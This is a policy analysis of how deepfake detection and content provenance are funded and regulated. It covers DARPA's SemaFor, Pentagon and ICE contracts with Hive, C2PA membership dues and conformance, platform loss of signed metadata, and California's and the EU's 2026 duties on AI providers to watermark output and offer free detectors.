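The evidence on how well SemaFor's tools worked comes mainly from people who took part in the programme. Cassani and Bautista's *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace* finds both strengths and weaknesses in results from 111 evaluation tasks. Cassani and Bautista work at Aptima, a defence contractor that led the programme's testing. Nextgov/FCW's article says SemaFor achieved higher detection rates than commercial products did at the time, but gives no figures for the comparison.

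### What happened to the tools

In March 2024, six months before SemaFor ended, DARPA (2024) opened an online catalogue of its open-source software and started AI FORCE, a series of small public contests to detect AI-generated images. Notebookcheck counted 19 components in the catalogue at its launch. Any researcher or company could use them, which makes them one of the few clear public goods from military spending on detection.

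But another organisation had to take on the software. In March 2025 DARPA signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. The institute took over AI FORCE and awards research grants at academic conferences, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). Under American law, this kind of agreement lets a federal agency share staff, equipment and results with a partner but not pay it, so the nonprofit has to find the money for its share of the work.

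DARPA also looked for paying customers. In slides shown to potential contractors in December 2024, DARPA (2024) mentioned a major news outlet and a company working with Hollywood as partners in exploring commercial uses. In May 2025 Aptima, which had led the tests of these tools, won a contract to identify markets and build prototypes for use outside the military, so it now has a commercial interest in their success. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* suggests newsrooms, election officials and social media companies as possible users.

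DARPA funds programmes for a few years and then moves on, so developers of its forensic tools have to look for other customers. That makes it hard to avoid the problem venture-funded companies face, which is that most newsrooms can't pay for the tools, although banks can. Fisher described the agency's measure of success as "creating a massive step forward", but forensic detectors need many small improvements after that.

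### The Pentagon's contract with Hive

In December 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the American armed forces, announced a $2.4 million contract for a deepfake detector, with an initial term of two years (MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Prototype Deepfake Detection Tech*). The supplier is Hive, an AI company in San Francisco (Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*). Under the contract, Hive supplies the intelligence community with models that check video, images and audio on the government's own computers, without an internet connection.

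Running the detector offline solves a problem that TrueMedia.org had, because an intelligence officer can check a secret recording without sending it to a company. But if the files never leave the building, Hive probably can't learn which fakes its detector missed, and it needs those files most for retraining.

Taxpayers can see what the government paid but have little means of telling whether it was worth it. In slides from April 2025, Hive reports that the Pentagon chose it from 35 competing products, and cites a University of Chicago study in which it did better than rival detectors and human experts. That study compared human art with AI-generated images, so it is good evidence that Hive can detect AI-generated art but weak evidence that it can detect a cloned voice or a faked battlefield video. Results from the intelligence agencies would be more useful, but the agencies, like banks,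 have little reason to publish them.

A contract worth $1.2 million a year is attractive but risky for a small company. Suppose a start-up has yearly revenue of $1.5 million, with $1.2 million coming from one agency. If the agency doesn't renew, the start-up loses 80% of its revenue at once and may have to dismiss the engineers who keep its detector current. While the contract lasts, it has a strong incentive to build whatever the agency asks for. Hive is better protected because it also sells content moderation to online platforms.

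Reality Defender has also competed for defence work, and in March 2025 it and another company, PeakMetrics, won a contest run by the Defense Innovation Unit and Japan's defence ministry with a joint system for spotting information warfare (PeakMetrics and Reality Defender (2025)). Government work can keep a company going between investment rounds, but it shifts engineers' time to military problems, just as bank contracts shift it to phone calls.

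### Investigating child abuse images

In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported a smaller contract, worth $150,000, between Hive and the Cyber Crimes Center, a unit of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The unit investigates child sexual abuse across borders. AI-generated abuse images now appear alongside photographs of real victims, and investigators want to find the real children first.

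This makes labelling a real image as AI-made a worse mistake than missing a fake. Suppose investigators seize 10,000 images, of which 9,000 show real children, and their detector wrongly labels 2% of real images as AI-made. It would send 180 images of real victims to the back of the queue. A missed fake wastes some of an investigator's time. An agency with this task needs a detector with a very low false-positive rate and should measure that rate separately.

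The unit bought the software without competitive bidding, citing the Chicago study and Hive's Pentagon contract. This saved time in an urgent field, but it also shows how one government contract can lead to another without a new test on the relevant material.

### Britain's challenge and evaluation work

Britain began with a contest, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which the Home Office (the interior ministry) launched in May 2024 with the government's science and technology department and the Alan Turing Institute. It set five problems based on the needs of police and other public bodies. Companies and universities submitted 17 proposals, and the organisers assembled about two million real and synthetic files to train and test detectors. Some of the ideas were developed further as proofs of concept.

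The contest let police forces see many products at once and let small firms meet officials who might buy from them. A successful demonstration doesn't show that an officer can use a tool in a criminal case, where defence lawyers will ask about its error rates. The collection of files is probably the contest's most valuable product, but if it stays within government, outside researchers can't check the results or use the files to improve their own detectors.

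In February 2026 the government announced it would develop a framework for evaluating detectors with Microsoft, other technology companies and academics. The framework is meant to test products against threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse, and to show industry what standard to meet. Microsoft had just hosted a second challenge, a four-day event with more than 350 participants, including Interpol.

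If a government evaluates detectors before buying them and publishes the scores, other buyers benefit too. A school or small charity could then choose a product without running the enormous tests needed to check a claim like Pangram's. Microsoft's role deserves scrutiny because the company develops both generators and detectors and may know in advance what the test will contain. The government could limit that advantage by keeping the final test files secret from every participant, as NIST does in many of its evaluations.

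### European grants for a free tool

The European Union has done more for journalists than DARPA or the Home Office. Its research programmes paid for InVID, which in 2017 released a free browser plug-in for checking videos, and then for two successors, WeVerify and vera.ai. The vera.ai project ran for three years from September 2022 on a grant of several million euros. Its partners included universities, the news agency AFP and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, so people who check videos for a living helped design the tools.

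The plug-in has more than 100,000 users. It can break a video into still frames and search the web for earlier copies, which often exposes an old clip with a false caption without an AI detector. Its more advanced functions, including detection of synthetic images, require registration, which is open to journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. This is a simple version of the tiered access that Leibowicz and colleagues proposed.

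The EU kept one tool running through a series of short grants, which TrueMedia.org's single donor did not manage to do for its tool. Every few years, the partners had to write a new proposal and combine maintenance with something new, because a proposal only to maintain existing software is unlikely to beat one for new research. This makes AFP's continued involvement important, since a news agency that uses the plug-in every day has a reason to maintain it after a grant ends.

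### The 2025 grant cancellations

Civilian research funding in the United States proved less secure. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science outside medicine, had granted millions of dollars for deepfake detection, according to Nextgov/FCW.

In April 2025, three months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the NSF announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if it could be used to restrict protected speech. It also cancelled many existing grants. Biometric Update's *Deepfake threats reveal contradictions in Trump administration’s AI governance plan* puts the cancelled grants at $328 million and says they included work on disinformation, election security, the modelling of AI risks and biometric spoofing. Research on biometric spoofing, which means fooling an identity check with a fake face or voice, is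 the closest of these to deepfake detection.

The article names no individual grants, and the $328 million covers a range of subjects, so only part of it can have been for detecting AI-made media. If the figure counts each grant at its full value, it also includes money researchers had spent before the cancellation. Detection research therefore lost money, but probably much less than $328 million. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered the government to restore cancelled grants to researchers at the University of California, but the order did not help researchers elsewhere.

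The administration argued that such research had supported government censorship. Biometric Update rejects this. The argument is weak for forensic detectors, which estimate whether a video is synthetic but don't control whether anyone can post it. It is stronger for SemaFor's characterisation tools, which were supposed to infer whether somebody had falsified media maliciously. A government that used such a tool on its own citizens' posts would deserve suspicion.

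Military detection work continued, however. Aptima's commercialisation contract came a month after the NSF's announcement, under the same president. Politicians of both parties find it easier to pay for defence against foreign enemies than for studies of what Americans believe. A researcher who wants steady funding may therefore describe the next detector as a weapon against foreign propaganda, even if scammers and bullies do more harm with deepfakes.

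### A proposal for steady funding

Three months before the cancellations, Di Cooke proposed long-term civilian funding in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group in Washington. Under the plan, NIST would establish permanent research centres at universities, maintain a national collection of synthetic and authentic media, and run regular prize contests. Congress would fund all three for several years at a time and require matching funds from others.

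The collection is the strongest part of the plan. Cooke argues that many academic researchers can't afford to build and update their own datasets. This fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that training data may explain much of the gap between open and commercial detectors. Cooke suggests that AI providers could contribute samples. A permanent body could ask for new ones whenever a generator changes, whereas a researcher with a single grant can collect them only once.

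Cooke's evidence for cash prizes is weaker. The memo compares the $1 million contest in 2019 with one in 2024 that offered no money and attracted half as many participants. The prize money may well explain the difference, but two contests five years apart also differ in publicity, difficulty and the number of rival contests.

Congress had already authorised two prize contests, and their history shows why the plan stresses funding. American lawmakers usually authorise a programme in one law and fund it in another. The defence act for 2020 authorised $5 million for a contest to detect machine-made media, but Congress never provided the money. The act for 2024 authorised a contest on detecting and watermarking generative AI, but included no prize money. Neither contest had taken place by January 2025, when Cooke was writing.

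The proposal's timing was also unlucky. It called on the 118th Congress to act, but that Congress had ended two weeks earlier. Three days after publication, Trump revoked the executive order on AI that had directed much of NIST's work on synthetic media. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline for forensic evidence. That would help courts, but the recommendation provides no research budget.

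The Take It Down Act, one of the bills Cooke listed as creating a need for these tools, became law in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. Platforms have to pay for that work themselves.

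## Industry dues: the C2PA standard for signed metadata

Industry pays most of the cost of signed metadata. Companies that make cameras, software and AI systems pay dues to C2PA, which writes the standard, and also pay to use the standard in their own products.

Suppose a photographer photographs a flood with a camera that signs its pictures. A newspaper publishes the picture, a reader shares it on a social media platform, and a stranger there wants to know whether it is real. Seven things have to go right before the stranger gets an answer, and different parties pay for them.

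| Step | Who pays | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | C2PA's steering and general members | $27,000 or $5,000 a year each, plus staff time |
| Building it into the camera | The camera maker, then its customers | Design work and secure hardware |
| Testing the product | The camera maker | Staff time for documents and a legal agreement |
| Certificate | The camera maker | Each certificate authority sets its own price; SSL.com offers one free |
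| Time stamp | Whoever runs the signing software | SSL.com includes 10,000 a year in its free offer |
| Keeping the metadata | The newspaper and the platform | Engineering time and a little storage |
| Checking it | The operators of free checking websites | Nothing for the stranger except time |

### Dues and votes

C2PA has three levels of membership. According to a June 2025 presentation by C2PA, steering members join by invitation and pay $27,000 a year, general members apply and pay $5,000 a year, and anyone can become a contributor for free. The membership agreement from the Joint Development Foundation, C2PA's legal home, lists the same fees. Nonprofits can get a lower rate from C2PA. Steering and general members must also join the Linux Foundation at extra cost.

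In November 2026 the steering members were Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic, which sells image verification. C2PA's *Membership* also lists several hundred contributors and 37 general members, including Canon, Nikon, Leica, Samsung, the Associated Press and WITNESS.

If every paying member paid the full rate, the dues would come to $482,000 a year. The Linux Foundation keeps 9% for administration, which leaves about $439,000, less than a fifth of what TrueMedia.org spent in 2024. C2PA can operate on so little because its member companies pay their own employees to write much of the standard.

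Most members therefore pay no dues. The contributors include Bank of America, the New York Times and Intel, which had a seat on the first steering committee. Free riding on this scale would end a detector that 1,000 newsrooms had to fund together, but C2PA has survived it. A $27,000 fee is trivial for Google or Sony. Each probably gains more than that from having a say in a standard its own products may have to follow, so it would have reason to pay even if nobody else did.

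Dues also buy a vote when a working group fails to reach consensus. Contributors can propose text and join the working groups that the steering committee opens to them, but they don't get this vote. At least three-quarters of the group's regularly attending paying members must agree, with one vote each. If all 48 paying members regularly attended the same working group, the 37 general members could reach the necessary 36 votes without any steering members.

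C2PA's steering committee has to approve the final text of the standard. It looks for consensus first, but a disputed decision takes nine of its 11 votes if all are eligible, so any three members can block it. The members Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all own large social platforms, and together they could block a rule requiring platforms to keep signed metadata. There is no public evidence that they have done so.

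Critics have found weaknesses in the specification. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the specification makes only two security claims, which are that checking software can detect tampering with the signed record and changes to the file outside a set of excluded positions. Someone could therefore alter data in those positions without breaking the signature. The paper also says that C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers. Modest security claims suit companies that would otherwise have to build something stricter, but they also make the standard easier for everyone to adopt, so they are weak evidence that the largest payers shaped the standard in their own favor.

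C2PA's defenders can also point out that, according to C2PA's *FAQs*, anyone can implement the specification without joining or paying a licence fee. The membership agreement commits participants to license their essential patents free of charge, although a member can exclude a patent by giving notice before C2PA adopts the text.

### Building and testing the camera

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its photographs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A camera maker has to design the feature and protect the secret key that signs each picture, and it recovers the cost in the camera's price. Software developers have an easier start because the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe project, gives away open-source tools that create and read the signed metadata.

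C2PA had no formal way to check that a product followed the specification until it began a conformance programme in June 2025. Applicants must describe how the product creates and stores its keys and how it prevents misuse, and work through questions with the programme's staff, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains. The higher of the two assurance levels requires hardware that protects the key. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach that level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

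At launch, applicants assessed their own compliance. Scott Perry, who helped design the programme, explained in Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) that C2PA could not yet verify that companies met the specification. He expected independent checks and a fee to follow. Self-assessment keeps the programme cheap and quick, but it gives the public less assurance than the word "conformance" suggests.

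Independent checks would also address a conflict of interest. C2PA's steering committee governs the programme, and a Google employee co-chairs the task force that runs it, so Google helps administer the programme that gave its own phone the top rating. The phone may well deserve that rating, but one from an outside laboratory would be more convincing.

Preparing an application costs about the same however many customers a product has. If that takes $50,000 of staff time, a manufacturer that sells ten million phones spends half a cent per phone, while a start-up whose camera app has 500 paying users spends $100 per user. The start-up pays no dues or licence fee, but the staff time is its main expense. It could skip the programme and still write valid C2PA records, but it couldn't get a certificate that checking software trusts.

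A small newspaper doesn't need to apply if it uses a camera, editing program or online service that has already passed. But the certificate then identifies the product that signed the picture, not the newspaper. To add its own name verifiably, the newspaper needs an additional identity record under a separate specification, as Shanley (2026) explains in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*. Readers are more likely to trust a local newspaper's name than the name of editing software, so the additional record could be more useful to the newspaper than the basic signature.

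### Certificates and time stamps

Once the camera has passed, its maker needs a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. Software that checks the flood picture looks for a signature traceable to one of these authorities. If it finds a signature from anyone else, it can confirm that the record is intact but not that a tested product made it. C2PA ran an interim trust list for early products and froze it on 1 January 2026, so newcomers must now go through the conformance programme.

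C2PA decides which certificate authorities are on the list but lets them set their own prices, which may vary with the assurance level. The authorities SSL.com, DigiCert, TrustAsia and Cybertrust Japan are general members of C2PA, so they can vote in working groups on a standard that creates demand for their certificates. Their expertise in running such a system is a good reason to include them, but they have little reason to favour rules that would make certificates unnecessary.

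Competition may still bring prices down. In 2026 SSL.com began offering small developers a free certificate at the lower assurance level. It lasts one year and comes with up to 10,000 time stamps, which keep a record valid after the certificate expires. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, SSL.com's chief executive, Leo Grove, argues that a standard stalls if only large enterprises can afford to take part.

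The offer also makes commercial sense. Ten thousand time stamps a year, or about 27 a day, may be enough for a small newsroom, but an app with 1,000 users who each took one picture a day would use them up in ten days. SSL.com sells a premium tier with technical support, automation and warranties to customers who need more. A start-up that has built its product around SSL.com's free certificate is likely to stay as it grows.

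Premium customers also get document templates and access to specialists who can help them through the conformance programme, according to SSL.com's guide, *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. A developer has to pass the programme before it can receive the free certificate. SSL.com therefore gives away the certificate but charges for help with passing, which is probably the harder step.

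A certificate also needs upkeep. Shanley lists renewing it, guarding keys, monitoring the service and keeping up with changes to the specification. DigiCert, which published the article, sells a service that does all this, so it benefits if customers think the job is difficult. The list is still plausible, and a two-person software company would struggle with the work.

### How Let's Encrypt gives certificates away

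Websites need certificates too, so that browsers can connect to them securely. Let's Encrypt has issued them for free since 2015. It belongs to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), an American nonprofit with about 25 staff. The number of websites Let's Encrypt served grew from 492 million to 762 million during 2025, according to ISRG (2025).

ISRG spent $7.93 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*. That is about 1.6 cents for each of the 492 million websites, and it includes ISRG's other projects. Let's Encrypt directly accounted for only about half of ISRG's spending in 2025. The cost is low because issuing and renewing certificates is nearly all automated. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the site's address, and later renews the certificate.

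Sponsors provided 40% of ISRG's income in the first ten months of 2025, and grants and donations provided most of the rest. Some sponsors save money or please customers by keeping Let's Encrypt running, which is a steadier motive than concern about the next election. Farrell (2020), writing for the web hosting company Hawk Host, cited the free certificates its customers receive as one reason it was sponsoring Let's Encrypt for a fifth year.

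Let's Encrypt also asked its largest sponsors for much more than C2PA does. Its old price list, *Become a Sponsor*, put the top level at $350,000 a year, or $300,000 with a three-year commitment. Long commitments make it easier to hire permanent engineers. Cisco and Akamai renewed at the top level in 2016, according to eWeek's *Let's Encrypt Internet Security Initiative Exits Beta*.

Even so, ISRG spent $2.65 million more than it received in 2023, a shortfall about as large as TrueMedia.org's entire 2024 budget. ISRG had begun the year with $5.9 million in net assets, so it could carry on, and its income recovered in 2024. In 2026 it announced €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body, to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers that could break today's encryption.

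A nonprofit could try to do the same for C2PA certificates, but it couldn't automate as much. A program can check whether someone controls a website, but judging whether a camera protects its signing key takes a person who understands the design. But there are far fewer camera and software makers than websites. If 400 small developers applied each year, and reviewing and certifying each one's product cost $5,000, the total would be $2 million, about a quarter of ISRG's budget in 2024. C2PA's steering members could cover that by each paying about $180,000 more, roughly half of what Let's Encrypt once charged its top sponsors.

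### Where the metadata disappears

The flood picture leaves the camera with a valid record, but the record may not survive if the newspaper's website resizes the picture for phones. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, regularly checks images on a sample of websites that includes news outlets in several countries. On 1 July 2026, only 15 of 6,845 images had a C2PA record, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, and four of those were on IPTC's own site. One image had been changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network compresses it again.

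OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed the outermost record of any of them, though Adobe's three could include edited photographs taken with a camera that signs its images. The crawl can't show how many of the other images once had a record and lost it. Many probably never had one, because most cameras in use can't sign.

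Social media platforms are a greater obstacle. In October 2025 the news site Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 (33%). Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Two later audits had better results, shown here as the share of AI-made uploads that each platform labelled.

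| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Indicator used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used 17 files from ten tools and uploaded them all on one day. The platforms have probably improved, but the audits can't show by how much because they used different files and one used only 17. Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% in particular may be largely due to the choice of tools.

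Some failures occurred because Meta's image generator marks its output with an older kind of metadata. IPTC reports that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't recognise some of these images, although Instagram did. Indicator noted that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA records to its images, despite its seat on the steering committee. Rijsbosch and colleagues still found none in their Meta image six months later. TikTok, also on the committee, failed to label either of the OpenAI files in their test, although both had valid C2PA records.

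An AI label doesn't help with the flood picture, because it is a real photograph. The stranger needs the platform to keep the camera's record and show it. Where the platforms allowed it, Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the files they had posted, and found that most of the original metadata was gone. TikTok consistently added C2PA records of its own AI labels. The watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read mostly survived. The files were all AI-made, but a platform that deletes their C2PA records is likely to delete a camera's record too.

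Signed metadata can be lost at each step between the camera and the viewer. If the editing software, the newspaper's website and the platform each independently kept the record 70% of the time, it would reach the viewer only 34% of the time. The camera maker, the photographer and the newspaper would have paid for a signature that usually disappears. A platform that deletes it bears almost none of that loss, so deletion is an externality, much like the harm from a cheap forgery.

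C2PA's rules do little to correct this problem. The membership agreement expressly leaves members free not to market any product based on the standard, so a company can help approve the specification and still ignore it. The conformance programme covers products that create records, products that read them, and certificate authorities, but it has no separate category for platforms that only pass files on. Membership hasn't corrected the problem, but California's coming duties on large platforms and camera makers may do so.

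Young and colleagues recommend a technical remedy, a watermark that leads back to a stored copy of the record. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with Australian, Canadian and British cyber agencies, adds fingerprint matching as a second way to find the copy. Watermarks survived in the September 2026 test, which suggests that the remedy could work. But somebody would have to store the records and run the matching service for as long as people might want to check old photographs, and C2PA's present dues would cover little of the cost.

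The last step, checking the flood picture, is free for the stranger. The Content Authenticity Initiative runs a website that reads C2PA records, and OpenAI and Google offer tools for checking whether their own systems made a file. If a platform has deleted the picture's record, the website will find nothing, and the stranger can't tell whether the platform removed the signature or the camera never signed the picture.

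## Duties to provide a free detector: California and the European Union

When someone makes a forgery with an AI system, the system's provider pays nothing towards the cost of checking it. A government can correct this by charging the provider or by making it do some of the work. California and the European Union have taken the second approach. Since August 2026, both have required AI providers to mark what their systems produce and to give people a free way to detect the marks.

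Seat belt laws follow the same principle. Each carmaker has to fit the belts, and its customers pay slightly more for the car. The government doesn't tax carmakers and buy the belts itself.

Requiring AI providers to offer a free detector has some practical advantages. No agency has to collect money or decide who deserves it. The duty continues every year, so nobody has to persuade donors to give again after an uneventful election. The provider is also the only company that can watermark every file before it leaves the system.

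But money is more flexible than a duty. A regulator could spend $10 million from Google on detecting fakes made with other companies' systems, whereas a duty to find Google's marks produces only a detector for those marks. A duty also leaves the provider to decide how good to make the detector. Suppose it could spend $1 million a year on a detector that recognises 70% of its images in circulation, or $3 million on one that recognises 90%. If the law accepts either, the provider has little reason to spend the extra $2 million, because newsrooms and platforms would get nearly all the benefit.

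A law can also protect companies that mark their output from losing customers to those that don't. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a text watermark that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages but had not released it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival didn't. If the law requires every rival to mark its text, the only unmarked alternatives are open models and companies that ignore the law.

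### California's AI Transparency Act

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was available in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. It took effect for these providers on 2 August 2026, after a seven-month delay.

Two months later, on 30 September, a new law, SB 1000, removed the act's user threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A student who builds an image generator and puts it online now has the same basic duties as Google. The act covers images, video and audio, but not text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

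The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news organisation, requires every provider to offer a free "disclosure verification tool". Users must be able to upload a file or paste a link and find out whether the provider's system created or altered it. Cropping, resizing and other minor changes don't count as alterations. Other software must also be able to use the tool, so a newsroom could build it into its own systems. The provider may restrict access to prevent misuse, but it can't demand more personal information than it needs to comply.

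The provider must also put a hidden mark in each file for the tool to find. The mark gives, directly or through a link, the names of the provider and the system, the system's version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the file or altered an existing one. Where technically feasible, the mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". SB 1000 dropped an earlier duty to also offer users a visible label.

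The original act called the tool an "AI detection tool", which sounds like a forensic detector. The new name is clearer, because a tool that reads the provider's own marks appears to satisfy the act. The act sets no minimum accuracy. Providers must collect feedback and use it in any attempt to improve the tool, but they don't have to try to improve it.

Removing the threshold created a problem for small developers, who have few users to spread the cost over, as with C2PA's conformance programme. SB 1000 addresses this by letting providers send users to someone else's tool, as long as it can read the providers' marks. If marking files and running a detector cost $500,000 a year, 200 small developers who shared one system would each pay $2,500.

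Detector companies can't charge the public for the tool, but they could charge the developers whose files it reads. Those developers have a reason to choose the cheapest service that satisfies the law, and no particular reason to pay extra for accuracy.

A provider that breaks the rules owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue, but private citizens can't. If a missing detector counts as one violation a day, the penalty comes to about $1.8 million a year. This could bankrupt a start-up, but Google might spend more than that on the engineers needed to build a good detector. A company of that size may worry more about the publicity than the penalty.

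From 1 January 2027, the act will also apply to social media platforms, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. A companion law, AB 2713 (text published by CalMatters), revised their duties. The platforms must look for records of a file's origin, tell users whether a record identifies the file as AI-made or captured by a camera, and let them inspect the details. They must not knowingly strip the records if keeping them is technically feasible. These duties apply only to records that meet or work with widely adopted standards, which in practice probably means C2PA.

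The platform rule could help the photographer of the flood picture. In the earlier example, the signed metadata reached the viewer 34% of the time, and a platform that always kept it would raise that to 49%. The newspaper's website, which the act doesn't cover, could still remove the metadata.

From the same date, websites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't mark its output. This rule covers some of the open models that would otherwise go without watermarking, but a user can still switch off the marking after the download, and a website outside California's jurisdiction can ignore the rule.

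Camera and phone makers must ensure that any device first produced for sale in California from 2028 onward records the maker's name, the model, and the date and time in each picture or recording by default, as far as is technically feasible. Older devices are exempt, and people keep cameras for years, so unsigned photographs will remain common well into the 2030s.

### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

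The European rule covers text as well, but gives much less detail. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust (able to withstand changes to the file) and interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems). Providers need to meet these standards only as far as is technically feasible, and they can take cost into account.

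The EU gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 a four-month grace period (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Since it ended, a provider that doesn't mark its output has risked a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, which is far harder to dismiss as a business expense than California's $5,000 a day.

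| Date | Where | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | California | Free detector and hidden marks for large providers |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Marking and detection for new systems |
| 30 September 2026 | California | Same duties for providers of any size |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Marking and detection for older systems |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must keep and show records of origin; download sites must not knowingly offer systems that don't mark output |
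| 2 February 2027 | EU | Watermark detectors of companies that signed the Code must work together |
| 1 January 2028 | California | New cameras and phones must record origin by default |

The practical instructions are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, companies that sign can show compliance more simply, because enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Those that don't sign must satisfy Article 50(2) some other way. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the three academics who led the section for providers credit the state's act with an "instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate the rules.

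In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) ask for both signed metadata and a watermark on most files. The metadata can hold more information, but the watermark is harder to lose. Suppose the metadata reaches the viewer 30% of the time and the watermark 80%. If the two fail independently, at least one gets through 86% of the time. Adding metadata to the watermark raises the chance only from 80% to 86%, but when the metadata does get through, the viewer also learns more about the file.

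Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and texts of up to about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) need neither. A system built into a physical product also needs only one layer of marking if its output stays inside the product.

Providers that sign must offer a free detector for every kind of mark they use. The detector can be a published specification that others build from, a piece of software, or an online service. The choice affects who pays the running costs. If the provider publishes software, a platform that scans a million uploads a day runs the checks on its own computers. If the provider offers only an online service and each check costs a tenth of a cent, the provider would pay $365,000 a year for that platform's checks.

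A provider with fewer than a million monthly users can charge for very heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. It can never charge journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, civil society groups or the authorities, or limit their use. A newsroom with ten doubtful clips a week can therefore check them for a signatory's marks for free, whereas Reality Defender's small plan would cost it $4,788 a year.

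The Code also addresses two problems that TrueMedia.org's users had. TrueMedia.org could use any file they submitted, whereas the Code's signatories must delete files immediately after checking them. TrueMedia.org also gave its users only six days' notice before shutting down. Under the Code, a signatory that retires a detector must replace it with one that is at least as good and can read the old marks. A signatory that goes out of business must hand its own detector to the authorities so that they can still identify the files it marked.

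The Code encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to keep the metadata, but it places no firm duty on platforms to preserve marks. California will make keeping the metadata mandatory from January, and Europeans may benefit if platforms use the same software everywhere.

### Checking one file with many detectors

People checking watermarks still have to try each provider's system in turn (IPTC, 2026). A newsroom that ran ten clips a week through 13 companies' checkers would make 130 checks. Each check is free, but at two minutes each they would take more than four hours of staff time a week.

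The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to solve this. They can agree on a standard connection that passes a file to the right detector, or mark each file with a public "signpost" that tells the user which detector to try. They can also run a shared detector that any other signatory may join, or use another method that works equally well.

A shared detector would help users most, but each signatory has an incentive to let the others pay for it. The legal deadline makes waiting harder, though the signatories can meet it with a detector that barely works.

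Providers have already begun to adopt common technology. Google had been watermarking its output for years before the duties began. By the time of its 2025 paper on SynthID, its watermarking system, it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI and other companies have since adopted SynthID, which saves them much of the research cost. A common watermark also makes a common checker easier to build. But a reliable way to defeat SynthID would put the marks of every company using it at risk at once, and Google's competitors now depend on Google to keep it secure.

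Meta has its own watermarking system, so a reporter who gets no result from Google's and OpenAI's public checkers still doesn't know whether Meta's image generator made the picture.

### The first test of the detectors

Before the duties began, there was little evidence on whether providers marked their output, a question that *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) called largely unexamined. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS carried out what they call the first comprehensive census and evaluation of providers' own detectors.

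They chose 13 companies that exceeded California's original threshold, according to outside estimates of web traffic. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; image companies such as Adobe and Midjourney; the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia; and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

Seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own company's generator. The results come from 243 tests.

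The missing detectors are easy to explain, since the duty had only just begun and some companies may have waited to see whether California would change it. The missed images are more worrying, because a provider has a great advantage over a forensic detector: it chose the mark and knows exactly what to look for. But recognising every image is a strict standard. A detector fails whether it misses one image or nearly all of them, so the result doesn't show how many images the other five missed.

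The test also doesn't show how many companies are breaking the law today. SB 1000 now lets a company without its own detector comply by sending users to a suitable outside tool, and in August, Europe's grace period for older systems still had almost four months left. Repeating the test in 2027, with the same files for every company, would be more informative.

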